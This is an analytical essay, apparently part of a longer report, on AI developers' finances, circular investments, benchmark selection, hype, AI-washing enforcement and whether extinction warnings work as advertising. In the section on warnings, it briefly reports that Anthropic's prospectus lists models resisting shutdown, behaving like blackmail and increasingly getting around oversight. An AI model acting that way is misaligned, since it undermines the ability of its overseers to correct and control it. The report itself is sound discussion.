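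A simplified example shows why a supplier might accept worse odds than other investors. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of a developer's shares, and the developer spends the money on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $3 billion to make. The chipmaker gets its $10 billion back and holds the shares for a net cost of $3 billion. But it has an advantage over other investors only if the chips would otherwise have gone unsold. If another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, the chipmaker gave up as much for its shares as any other investor.

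In the Amazon case, the new funding could cover at most 14% of the minimum payments. At least $95 billion has to come from Anthropic's customers or from other investors. So the deal does not show that demand for Claude is fake, and Anthropic might have spent the money on computing power even if a bank had provided it. But Amazon would lose both sales and share value if Anthropic failed.

Outsiders also find it hard to trace the money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and counted 18 relationships with suppliers, investors and data centre hosts. The two sides named each other in only four of them. Amazon was one of the four, but its valuation of the Anthropic notes it held differed from Anthropic's by $15.7 billion. The internet company Akamai named Anthropic in its filings, but Anthropic's prospectus did not name Akamai,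 although Anthropic had committed about $11.6 billion to it.

Amazon's financial ties to Anthropic have a mixed effect on Anthropic's appetite for risk. The capacity milestones attached to Amazon's funding encourage Anthropic to expand, and Amazon benefits from that growth as a seller. But Anthropic also owes Amazon money until 2036, so Amazon would lose many years of payments if a gamble ruined Anthropic in 2029.

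Nvidia does this on a larger scale. It put $58.1 billion into AI companies' shares in nine months, nearly twelve times as much as a year earlier, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months*. An analyst quoted in the article calls Nvidia "double exposed" to a slowdown. Uberti, Mollica and Galkina (2026), in *Nvidia Is the Central Bank to AI’s Circular Economy*, count at least 293 deals since 2023 and put the portfolio at more than $100 billion. It includes a tenth of CoreWeave, which buys Nvidia's chips and rents them out. But the $58.1 billion is about half of what Nvidia took in during its latest quarter, so most of the money for its chips came from elsewhere. Nvidia's planned investment in OpenAI also shrank, from $100 billion in a letter of intent to $30 billion of shares, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks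 From $100B to $30B* (2026).

### Why a trillion-dollar company might be careful

The two-plan example leaves out what the company could earn later. Suppose shareholders also get future profits worth F today, but only if the company survives. With obligations of 80, the safe plan now gives shareholders 20 + F, and the risky plan gives them 51 + 0.3F. They prefer the safe plan if F is greater than about 44.

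Economists who study banks call these future profits franchise value. A profitable banking licence is worth something only while the bank stays open, so the bank's owner has a reason to avoid failure even when depositors or taxpayers would bear most of the immediate loss. By the same reasoning, Anthropic has much more to lose now than it did as a start-up. Most of its valuation is expected profit, which a serious accident could take away through lawsuits, new laws or the departure of business customers.

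The argument is weaker if a cautious developer could lose its future profits to a competitor with a better model. Suppose a developer that follows the safe plan has only an even chance of keeping those profits. The safe plan then gives shareholders 20 + 0.5F, and they prefer it only if F exceeds 155. If the chance falls to 30%, no amount of future profit is enough to make them prefer it. A high valuation favours caution only if the people in charge think that an accident threatens it more than a competitor does. It also gives them no reason to avoid harm that nobody would trace to the company.

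Trout describes a more formal model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a company can go bankrupt either because an accident costs too much or because ordinary profits are too low. If accidents are the main threat, the company may take more care than is efficient. If low profits are the main threat, it takes less care than limited liability alone would lead it to take, because spending on precautions makes bankruptcy more likely.

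Evans and Gilpatric had pollution in mind, where precautions cost money and win no customers. Some AI safeguards can bring in revenue. A bank, for example, may pay more for an AI model that does not leak its data. Work to prevent an AI model from helping someone make a biological weapon is closer to pollution control, since most of the potential victims are not customers. Evans and Gilpatric's model also fits an established factory better than a developer betting on a new product. When profits are likely to be either very high or very low, the relation between a company's wealth and how much care it takes becomes less regular.

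Shareholders who own many companies have another reason to want caution. Before Anthropic's IPO, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* expected most institutional investors to "effectively index" the big AI companies, meaning they would hold all of them. Suppose a pension fund owns 2% of every company on the stock market. If a hasty release added $100 billion to one developer's value but caused cyberattacks that cost other listed companies $300 billion, the fund would gain $2 billion and lose $6 billion. It would also gain little if one developer took customers from another, because it owns both.

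This covers only harm that lowers share prices. Deaths, lost privacy and damage to people who own no shares mostly don't appear in the fund's accounts. A fund that holds only AI companies would also escape much of the damage to banks and hospitals. Diversification reduces a fund's loss if any single developer fails, which partly offsets its motive for caution. To change anything, the fund would have to learn of the risk before release and have enough votes to influence the decision, and outside shareholders in these companies often lack those votes. The argument explains why diversified investors might ask for care, but it isn't evidence that they have done so.

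### When money became scarcer in autumn 2026

Nvidia's shares fell by 47.5% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq index by 17.9% between October 6 and November 20, 2026, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). Lenders were also becoming more reluctant to provide money. The fall raised the question of whether developers take fewer risks when money is hard to get.

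Croucher (2026), in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*, expects companies to spend more carefully when capital is scarce. When money is cheap, they buy chips and build data centres before they know who will pay for them, and more selective investors would stop this. Nvidia has already said it will be "disciplined and selective" in supporting its customers. Croucher cites the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s as a precedent. Like the railroad boom, it left useful networks but bankrupted many of the companies that built them. This is a good argument about wasted capital, but it doesn't show that developers will test their models more carefully, because a company that has to save money can cut safety research as well as data centres.

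The two-plan example suggests that a fall in value can make shareholders more reckless. When the company owes 30, the safe plan gives shareholders 70 and the risky plan 66, so they choose the safe one. If the company's value under each plan halves but it still owes 30, the safe plan gives them 20 and the risky plan 28.5, so they prefer the risky one. They also have less future profit to lose if the company fails. But a gamble usually needs money up front, so a developer that is short of money may be more willing to take risks yet unable to train the larger model or build the larger data centre.

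Evidence from other industries suggests that financially weaker companies take less care. Trout cites research on airlines and workplace safety which found that companies with low profit margins had less safe products or more injuries. Trout notes that this fits the survival model but has other possible explanations, including a lack of cash for precautions. The findings may not fully apply to AI, because an airline saves money by putting off maintenance, whereas a developer that shortens its safety tests mainly saves time, which matters most when it urgently needs revenue or a competitor is close behind.

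There is no direct evidence yet on how AI developers respond, and the autumn fall is hard to interpret because high interest rates, voters' support for bans on new data centres and a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, all contributed to it. Some companies could also still raise money. Anthropic held its record IPO in the middle of the fall, and its shares still stood at $88.91 on November 20, above the offer price of $83. Five days later they rose while AI infrastructure shares kept falling (Deutscher, 2026, *AI infrastructure stocks continue their slide, but Anthropic closes higher*).

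OpenAI, by contrast, had to cut its fundraising target. In Evans and Gilpatric's terms, running out of money is a more immediate threat to OpenAI than to Anthropic, so OpenAI should be under more pressure to take less care. Comparing how long each company tests its next few models, and how many people it keeps on safety work, would only partly check that prediction, because the two companies also differ in their leaders, customers and legal structure. Two months is also too short to judge, since both companies must have planned their autumn releases well before the shares fell.

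## How claims about capability help a company raise money

A developer that runs short of money can spend less, or it can persuade investors that it will be worth more one day. Those investors are mostly buying future profit, which they have to estimate largely from what the company tells and shows them about its models. A believable claim about capability is therefore worth money to the company's owners.

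### What a more hopeful investor is worth

Suppose investors think a developer will end up worth either $10 trillion or nothing. If they think it has a 10% chance of success, they will value it at $1 trillion, including the money they are about to invest and ignoring interest. The developer then announces that its next model can do a research scientist's work, and they raise their estimate to 15% and their valuation to $1.5 trillion. If the developer needs $80 billion, roughly what Anthropic first offered in its IPO, its owners now give up 5.3% of the company instead of 8%.

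Whether the new investors get a fair deal depends on the true chance, which nobody knows at the time.

| True chance | Chance investors believe | Share sold for $80 billion | What that share is really worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 8% | $80 billion |
| 10% | 15% | 5.3% | $53 billion |
| 15% | 10% | 8% | $120 billion |
| 15% | 15% | 5.3% | $80 billion |

A successful exaggeration moves about $27 billion from the new investors to the existing owners. But a developer whose chance really is 15%, and who can't convince anyone of it, loses $40 billion. Honest companies have at least as much reason as dishonest ones to talk about their models, so profiting from a claim is poor evidence that the claim is false.

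Raising the estimated probability by five percentage points adds half a trillion dollars to this company's valuation, and no outsider could confirm or refute the difference. A water company can't raise its valuation in a comparable way, because its investors can look at last year's bills.

Stock markets have rewarded companies for claims with little substance. *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau, 2001) found that shares in companies that switched to an internet-style name during the dotcom boom gained about 74% more than overall market movements would have predicted in the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business the companies did online. *Beyond the AI hype*, a guide for policymakers published by the Centre for Future Generations in early 2025, reports that "AI washing", or advertising a product as AI when it contains little or none, also pays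 off with investors. A fund that puts $30 billion into OpenAI presumably investigates more carefully than someone buying shares in a renamed small company, so these results probably overstate how much words alone help a frontier developer raise money.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing by making it and the listener cannot check it. In the example, a developer with a 10% chance gains $27 billion if investors mistake it for one with a 15% chance. Both kinds of developer will therefore say their next model is extraordinary, and sensible investors will learn nothing from the claim.

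A signal is an action that a weaker company would find too expensive to copy. Suppose a public demonstration costs the stronger developer $1 billion. If faking it would cost the weaker one $40 billion, only the stronger one will put it on. If faking it would cost only $5 billion, both would put one on, and investors couldn't tell which company was stronger. Even a claim that costs nothing to make carries some information when the company has to raise more money next year, because investors who catch it exaggerating will trust its later claims less.

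A solved mathematical problem is among the hardest demonstrations of capability to fake. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer program checked the proof, so investors don't have to take OpenAI's word that it is correct.

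The program could not establish where the ideas came from. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026) reports a complaint by the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says the prompts Buckmaster typed into its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. The dispute matters to investors because agents that found the method unaided could probably do the same where no human has a lead. If the agents started from someone else's idea, they showed enormous technical power but less originality. No public evidence settles which happened. In November, Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof for the case with no outside force, and they too relied heavily on AI, as the mathematician Terence Tao described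 that month. Both sides' accounts therefore support the claim that AI can do mathematics at this level, at least alongside people.

Spending plans can also be signals if the company can't easily drop them. OpenAI's spending target rose sharply between February and July 2026, and a target that changes so easily can also be lowered. Anthropic's minimum payments to Google and Amazon would hurt the company if sales were weak, so signing them was good evidence that its managers believed their own forecasts. It was weaker evidence that the forecasts were right, since managers can sincerely believe a wrong forecast, and limited liability means that lenders and suppliers would bear part of the cost of the mistake.

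### Choosing which scores to publish

Developers usually announce a model with its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and they choose which scores to include. *GardenBench* (2026), a proposal for a small test that outsiders could run every day, points out that developers can leave out benchmarks on which the model does poorly. Its examples include an early Gemini model that scored 71.8% on MMLU, a broad academic exam, according to Google, but 65.2% when outside researchers tested it. Differences in how testers phrased the questions may explain some of the gap.

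A developer may leave out a benchmark score for reasons other than a poor result. The best models now score above 90% on MMLU, so it no longer separates them. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) found no MMLU scores for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 or Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, and treats such gaps as often deliberate, not a sign of poor performance. It adds that a developer may also drop a benchmark to save money or to position its product, and readers of an announcement usually can't tell which reason applies.

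Chatbot Arena provides much better evidence of selection. Visitors to this website compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better answer, and a high ranking brings a lot of publicity. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) combined records of two million of these contests and found that the site let a few developers test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

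Choosing the best of many versions raises the score even if all of them are equally good, because luck affects each result. If chance gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score among 27 identical models will average about 20 points above their true level. Meta's versions surely differed, so its choice partly reflected real quality, or at least a real ability to please voters. Singh and colleagues entered private versions of their own and confirmed that multiple attempts produce higher ratings. They also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data from all contests. In a separate experiment, a model trained heavily on such data won 49.9% of its comparisons on a related test, up from 23.5% without it. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, a smaller developer that competes in the same ranking.

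Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed part of this. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites an interview in which he said that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He knew the people involved and, having left Meta by then, had little reason to protect it.

Branford and Kraft also criticise OpenAI's use of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI promoted its o3 model in December 2024 with a FrontierMath score without mentioning that it had paid for the benchmark to be created. Epoch AI, the research group that built it, had agreed to keep the arrangement secret until the release, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. The version of o3 that customers could use later scored about 10% in Epoch's own test, compared with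 the roughly 25% OpenAI had announced for a version with more computing power.

Even so, the announcement was right about where the technology was going. The best score on FrontierMath's hardest tier was about 5% when the tier opened in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* Branford and Kraft suspect an economic or political motive behind the overselling of benchmark results. They may be right about the motive in these two cases, but the abilities could still have been real.

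If developers gamed benchmarks on a large scale, their models should do better than expected on the tests that appear in announcements. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared nine benchmarks on which a frontier developer had published at least one score with ten on which none had. It found no statistically significant evidence that developers had optimised for the published ones or reported them strategically. Nineteen benchmarks are too few to rule out a moderate effect, but the result makes it unlikely that gaming explains most of the rise in scores.

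Studies of AI in real work avoid some of these problems but also need checking. The Centre for Future Generations cites a trial in which AI helped radiologists find 29% more breast cancers, and a study in which scientists with AI discovered 44% more new materials. The trial's full results, which Gommers and colleagues published in January 2026, also favoured the AI. But MIT, where the materials study came from, disowned it in May 2025 and said it had no confidence in the data.

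### What research on hype explains

Sociologists studied promises about new technology long before chatbots, often in medicine. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, examined plans to transplant animal organs into people, a field that needed years of funding before it had anything to sell. They proposed studying how forecasts affect the present, for example by attracting money and attention, and comparing people's current hopes with their memories of earlier ones. They also expected forecasts to vary with the age of the field and how close the speaker was to the research.

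Researchers in this field call expectations "performative" because they help to bring about the future they describe. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017) quotes an influential article by van Lente and colleagues on how expectations attract "necessary allies". In the $10 trillion example, the extra money might buy chips that raise the true chance of success from 10% to 12%. The claim of 15% would still be an exaggeration, but a smaller one than before investors believed it. Joly and Le Renard (2021) warn that the need to win over several audiences encourages overselling, and that disappointment tends to follow because results generally take longer than expected.

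Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) argues in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that the promise of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, escapes this cycle. Buyers soon find out whether an ordinary hyped product works, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date. Because nobody can check that promise now, investors can go on believing it and paying for much longer. The lack of agreement on what AGI is, what people will use it for or how it will make money also helps. According to one press report cited in the paper, OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that earns at least $100 billion in profit.

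The idea fits some statements well. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, has said that if AGI solves humanity's basic problems, people will go on to "colonize the galaxy", a prediction no investor will be able to hold him to. But Belsunces Gonçalves bases the argument on the premise that AGI lacks "technical feasibility", citing researchers who think language models can't get there. Belsunces Gonçalves acknowledges that this premise was contentious in 2025, and it looks much weaker now. Systems built around language models have since settled famous open problems in mathematics, which many sceptics expected to require a kind of reasoning such models lacked. These results don't prove that AI will master every intellectual task, but they do mean that nobody can treat the impossibility of AGI as established and infer from it that those who forecast AGI are selling a fiction.

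The paper also suggests that forecasts of AGI often shift with funding cycles, but it doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds. Its own list includes a counterexample from 2011, more than a decade before the present investment boom, when Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. DeepMind was then a young company that needed investors, though, so self-interest may have influenced his forecast. The definition of deep hype still holds, because a promise can be impossible to check and useful for raising money even if the technology does arrive.

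*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) coins the word "glosslighting" for using a familiar term in a narrow technical sense while the audience hears the everyday one. If someone objects, the speaker can fall back on the technical definition. The paper traces the habit to the name "artificial intelligence", which John McCarthy coined in 1955 partly to attract funding for a summer workshop. Glosslighting doesn't require an intention to deceive, since the wording has the same effect on an investor whether or not the speaker planned it.

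LaCroix and colleagues discuss the word "agent," which ordinarily implies having goals and taking responsibility. In AI, it means a program that repeatedly generates text, uses software tools and reads the results until it reaches a stopping point. They conclude that what is new about "agentic" AI is less the mechanism than the label. Their description of the mechanism is accurate, but the mechanism puts no obvious limit on what the program can do, and OpenAI applied 10,000 such agents to Navier–Stokes. An investor who imagines the machine as too human may therefore still be right about how well it will sell. The word "alignment" supports their argument better, because the public hears a promise that AI will share human values, while the developer may have committed only to a score on a narrow test. The paper is a work of philosophy and doesn't measure whether investors pay more because of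 any of these words.

*Research as Resistance* (Sramek and Yatani, 2025) compares AI companies with companies that grew on investors' money rather than customers'. Its most extreme case is the office-rental firm WeWork, whose valuation fell from $47 billion to $361 million in four years. Sramek and Yatani thought AI companies seemed likely to follow a similar path. OpenAI and Anthropic now take in $27 billion a quarter between them, so WeWork is a poor guide to what their products are worth. Uber, another of the paper's examples of persistent losses, has since become profitable. Good sales don't refute the paper's separate complaint that such companies leave others to deal with the damage.

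### Claims with dates attached

A forecast with a date can be proved wrong, so it is more informative than a promise of abundance. The claims below come from several companies and include both forecasts and statements about finished work.

| Speaker and date | Claim | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind, 2011 | 50% chance of AGI by 2028 | Not yet due |
| Apple, 2024 | A far more capable Siri assistant for new iPhones | Did not arrive as advertised; Apple settled a lawsuit |
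| Dario Amodei, Anthropic, October 2024 | Very powerful AI as early as 2026, or much later | Partly met; the wording allows almost any outcome |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI, January 2025 | AI agents would soon join the workforce | Broadly right in software, early for most other work |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI would write 90% of code in three to six months | Too early for the industry; AI later came to write most code at leading developers |
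| Kevin Weil, OpenAI, October 2025 | GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős | Withdrawn within days |
| OpenAI, November 2025 | "Very small discoveries" in 2026, more significant ones in 2028 and beyond | Far too cautious |

The error in Weil's claim came to light because an expert read it. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the Erdős problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing solutions in published papers that he had not known about. That is useful, but it isn't solving an open problem. Although AI solved much harder open problems within a year, Weil's claim was inaccurate when he made it in October 2025.

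In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI predicted very small discoveries for 2026, but its agents solved Navier–Stokes that year. OpenAI published the forecast nearly five months before completing its March 2026 funding round, when a bolder one would have been very valuable. This makes it the strongest counterexample to the view that developers always exaggerate.

The table shows that developers' forecasts are neither worthless nor reliable. It can't be used to calculate their success rate, because people remember the claims that went spectacularly right or wrong, and developers make hundreds of duller ones.

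A statement against the speaker's interest usually deserves more weight, provided that it really is against that interest. On November 10, 2026, Elon Musk said that xAI's unreleased Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, according to the International Business Times UK. The admission is credible because Musk had an obvious reason to say the opposite. But he also promoted xAI's next model, predicting that Grok 5 would overtake Opus 5.5 within two or three months. And xAI's owner, SpaceX, rents computing power to Anthropic, so it gains when Anthropic does well.

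Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer them or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI that speeds up its own development would excite investors more than almost anything else, so denying that effect makes a developer less attractive to them. This matters less to Google than to most developers, because it pays for its AI from profits. It may also want to reassure governments, which have reason to fear AI that speeds up its own development. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless the effect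 appeared very recently or the laboratory means different things by a speed-up.

### Testers, customers and courts

Independent testers can now check many claims within weeks. In October 2026, Meta announced state-of-the-art results on agent tasks for its Muse Wonder models. Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, gave Muse Wonder 44 points on a general index, compared with 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Both results may be correct, because Meta's claim covered a narrower set of tasks and Artificial Analysis did not score the stronger version, Muse Wonder Full. A buyer who had seen only Meta's announcement would still have formed the wrong impression. But testers need funding too, and Epoch's secret arrangement with OpenAI is a reason to ask who pays them.

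Customers test a model by using it, and those who pay only for what they use can leave quickly, so an inflated claim about today's model soon loses the developer revenue. Customers can't yet test claims about what models will do in 2030, and claims of that kind matter most to the developer's valuation.

A buyer of shares in an IPO can sue over an important misstatement in the prospectus without proving that the company meant to deceive anyone. Damages depend roughly on the gap between the offer price and what the shares turn out to be worth. In the $10 trillion example, investors who paid $80 billion for shares worth $53 billion could claim about $27 billion, the same amount the owners gained. If buyers always discovered the misstatement and won, this would remove the incentive to exaggerate. Buyers could prove that a company invented a test result, but they have little hope of proving that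 its chance of success was 10% rather than 15%.

A company that raises money privately, as OpenAI still does, runs less legal risk from its claims than one going public, because its investors generally have to show that it deceived them knowingly or recklessly. US law also protects many forecasts by listed companies if they come with suitable warnings, but not forecasts a company makes in connection with its IPO. A chief executive can therefore speculate more freely on a call with investors a year after listing than in the prospectus.

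US authorities have punished false claims about AI under ordinary fraud and consumer law. *The First Real Test*, a briefing by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, describes the cases brought by federal prosecutors and by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles deceptive advertising, brought 13 such cases between 2024 and May 2026, according to DLA Piper's *FTC AI-washing action underscores enforcement in business-to-business context* (2026).

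| Company | What it allegedly claimed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphia, an investment adviser | AI that predicted which companies would succeed | $225,000 penalty |
| Global Predictions, an investment adviser | "Expert AI-driven forecasts" | $175,000 penalty |
| Kubient, an advertising company | AI that caught about 300% more fraud than rival products | Former chief executive sentenced to a year and a day in prison |
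| Nate, a shopping app | AI that completed purchases without people | Founder charged, pleaded not guilty |
| CMG and two smaller marketing firms | AI that listened to conversations near smart devices | $930,000 in total |
| Air AI | Large earnings for small businesses | $18 million judgment, of which it pays $50,000 |
| Apple | New AI features in Siri | $250 million settlement of a private lawsuit |

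The Kubient case is the closest parallel to a frontier developer's IPO, because the false claim about its software appeared in the offering documents. The SEC said the company had analysed "no actual data" to support it. The case against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, may matter more for the law. Quinn Emanuel describes it as the first case about AI disclosures heading for trial instead of a settlement, so it could clarify how far liability extends. Saniger raised over $40 million and claimed the app succeeded 93% to 97% of the time. Prosecutors say the true rate of automation was "effectively zero" and that contractors in a Philippine call centre placed the orders by hand. Investors have also filed more AI-related securities class actions, with seven in 2023, 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

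The FTC's penalties are often small. The operators of Air AI will pay $50,000 because they can't afford the rest of the penalty, CFO Dive reports. The FTC has also banned the company from marketing business opportunities. Workado, which sold software for detecting AI-written text, had to stop making accuracy claims it couldn't support. Outside academic writing, the software was right only about 53% of the time, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips.

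Holland & Knight (2026) describe a "dual approach" in which the FTC has cut back enforcement over what AI products can do but still pursues companies that lie about those capabilities. In December 2025 the FTC withdrew an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, after criticising one of the legal theories behind it as too broad.

Apple's settlement, by far the largest in the table, was with customers who accused it of advertising Siri features that did not exist. CTV News reports that Apple admitted no wrongdoing. According to The Next Web, about 36 million devices are eligible for payments of $25 to $95 each. The settlement comes to about $7 per eligible device, so it will cover those payments only if most owners don't claim.

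The companies in these cases described products that did not work as advertised or did not exist, and an investigator could compare the claim with the product. None of the cases involved a selective table of benchmark scores or a forecast about AGI. A court would have much less evidence against a developer that published five true scores and omitted a sixth, and almost no evidence against one that overstated its chance of building a $10 trillion company.

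## Whether warnings of danger work as advertising

Investors can sue a company that claims abilities its product lacks. Some critics of the AI industry think its most effective advertising is the warning that AI might kill everyone, which no court would punish. In their view, developers who talk about extinction are telling investors how powerful their models are. The argument intensified in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic with such a warning, seven weeks before the company published its prospectus.

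### From criti-hype to a sales pitch

Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" in a February 2021 essay. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), by Richard Seymour, gives Vinsel's definition as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". For example, a critic who writes that social media can control people's minds repeats what the industry tells its advertisers and adds only that this is bad. Vinsel was mainly complaining about people outside the companies. According to NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, a summary on an education policy centre's website, he later faulted academics for studying fashionable technologies not yet in wide use and neglecting harms people already suffer.

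Others applied the term "criti-hype" to the people selling AI. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* described predictions of ruin as what people tell you "when they're selling something". LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, praised Vinsel's essay and described criti-hype as work that magnifies "imagined dangers". Vinsel's definition does not include the word "imagined", which matters because a real danger can also be good publicity.

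*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) collected ways that talk of extinction might benefit AI companies. Such talk makes their products look sophisticated, encourages investment, gives executives influence over regulators and draws attention away from low pay, privacy and the use of other people's data. Media companies benefit as well, and academics with no commercial motive can end up helping AI companies by joining in.

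The critics of 2026 wrote after investors had put far more money into AI. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, argues that stories of escaping AI agents attract press coverage and impress potential investors, while the industry's real threat is to the environment. O'Connell (2026), in *For 10 years I've listened to people say AI will kill us*, also connects apocalyptic ideas with the industry's pursuit of capital. Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, notes that leading figures in AI gave similar warnings in March 2023, before investors put in hundreds of billions of dollars.

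The full charge has four steps:

1. A warning that AI could wipe out humanity implies that AI is extremely powerful.
2. Belief in that power attracts investors and customers.
3. The companies know this.
4. They therefore warn in order to sell.

Not all the critics go as far as the fourth step. Serazio calls the warnings part of the sale "intentional or not", and Seymour doesn't doubt that the Anthropic researchers who issued them in September believe what they say. Seymour adds that the danger gives the researchers a reason to keep building, since they think less careful people will otherwise get there first.

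### Does danger imply a valuable product?

A warning of danger can advertise a product only if the danger and the usefulness come from the same ability. The risk of cancer, for example, is no reason to buy cigarettes. But a model that can find flaws in a bank's software could help either a thief or the bank, so a warning about its hacking also describes its skill. Anthropic has also warned investors about failures of control. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) lists behaviour resembling blackmail, attempts to resist being shut down and growing success at getting around oversight. A bank that has to give the model access to its accounts would probably see such behaviour as a fault, though some readers might take it as a sign that the model is very clever.

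Warnings also tell investors what could go wrong for them. Take again the developer that will be worth either $10 trillion or nothing, and let p be the chance of success that investors see. Suppose they also think that, even if it succeeds, new laws or an accident will wipe out its profits with probability q. They will then value the company at

V = $10 trillion × p × (1 − q)

With p at 10% and q at 5%, the company is worth $950 billion. A frightening announcement that raises p to 12% and q to 15% increases its value to $1.02 trillion. If the same announcement raises q to 25%, the value falls to $900 billion. The value stays the same if q rises to about 21%. The second step of the charge therefore holds only if the warning adds more value by convincing investors of AI's power than it removes by making them expect a crackdown.

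The risk of extinction has little effect on how investors compare shares, because if everyone dies, shares in a shoe company will be as worthless as shares in Anthropic. An investor who fears extinction has no financial reason to prefer the shoe company, though they could spend the money now instead. Shareholders can therefore believe a warning of extinction and still pay a high price for shares in an AI developer, without finding the danger attractive.

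### Anthropic's television commercial

In July 2026 Anthropic ran a television commercial about fears of AI during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland. *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the commercial opens with a burning house, then a voice asks "Can AI be trusted?" over footage of software scanning faces in a crowd. Another voice asks "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?" before the picture cuts to a cemetery with hundreds of headstones. The tagline is "There's hope in hard questions", and Anthropic said it was the company's job to address those questions.

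This commercial is the clearest evidence that a developer has used fear of AI to promote itself. But it promotes Anthropic as trustworthy and hardly mentions what Claude can do. It would work by persuading people who already worry about AI to choose Anthropic over its rivals. A reputation for care helps only the company that has it, whereas under the four-step charge, a warning that makes AI seem powerful could raise every developer's valuation, including OpenAI's. Altman's response, "i thought this was satire", is easier to understand if he saw the commercial as an attempt to win customers from OpenAI.

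Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic also tries to attract business customers by stressing safety. She describes the combination of enormous risk and enormous potential as, in some ways, the company's main selling point. Many people online mocked the commercial, and there seem to be no public figures on whether it won any customers.

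Most AI advertising appears to be more cheerful than Anthropic's. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies choose and pay for every second of a commercial, so if they generally believed that fear sells, more commercials would probably look like Anthropic's.

### True, sincere or profitable

A warning can be true or false, sincere or insincere, and profitable or costly, in any combination. A profit motive is therefore not a reason to think that a warning is false, as critics sometimes assume, and sincerity doesn't prove that it isn't advertising, as defenders sometimes assume. As Serazio says of the latest warnings, the risks can be real and so can the rewards of a trillion-dollar IPO.

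Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. A small calculation shows how far that can go. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is extremely dangerous. The company would issue a warning with probability 0.9 if it were, and with probability 0.6 if it were not, because warnings are good publicity. After hearing the warning, the reader should put the chance at

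0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 7.3%

If the company would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, a reader who put the chance of danger at 5% before the warning should still put it at 5% afterward. A commercial motive can make a warning worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make the danger any less likely. The reader needs other evidence to judge the danger.

Some warnings of danger come from people who have no frontier model to sell. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about machines that could design better machines, and about the problem of controlling them. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, works at a university. Nate Soares heads a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. They may gain attention or donations from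 the subject, and they could all be wrong, but a wish to sell a frontier model can't explain their warnings.

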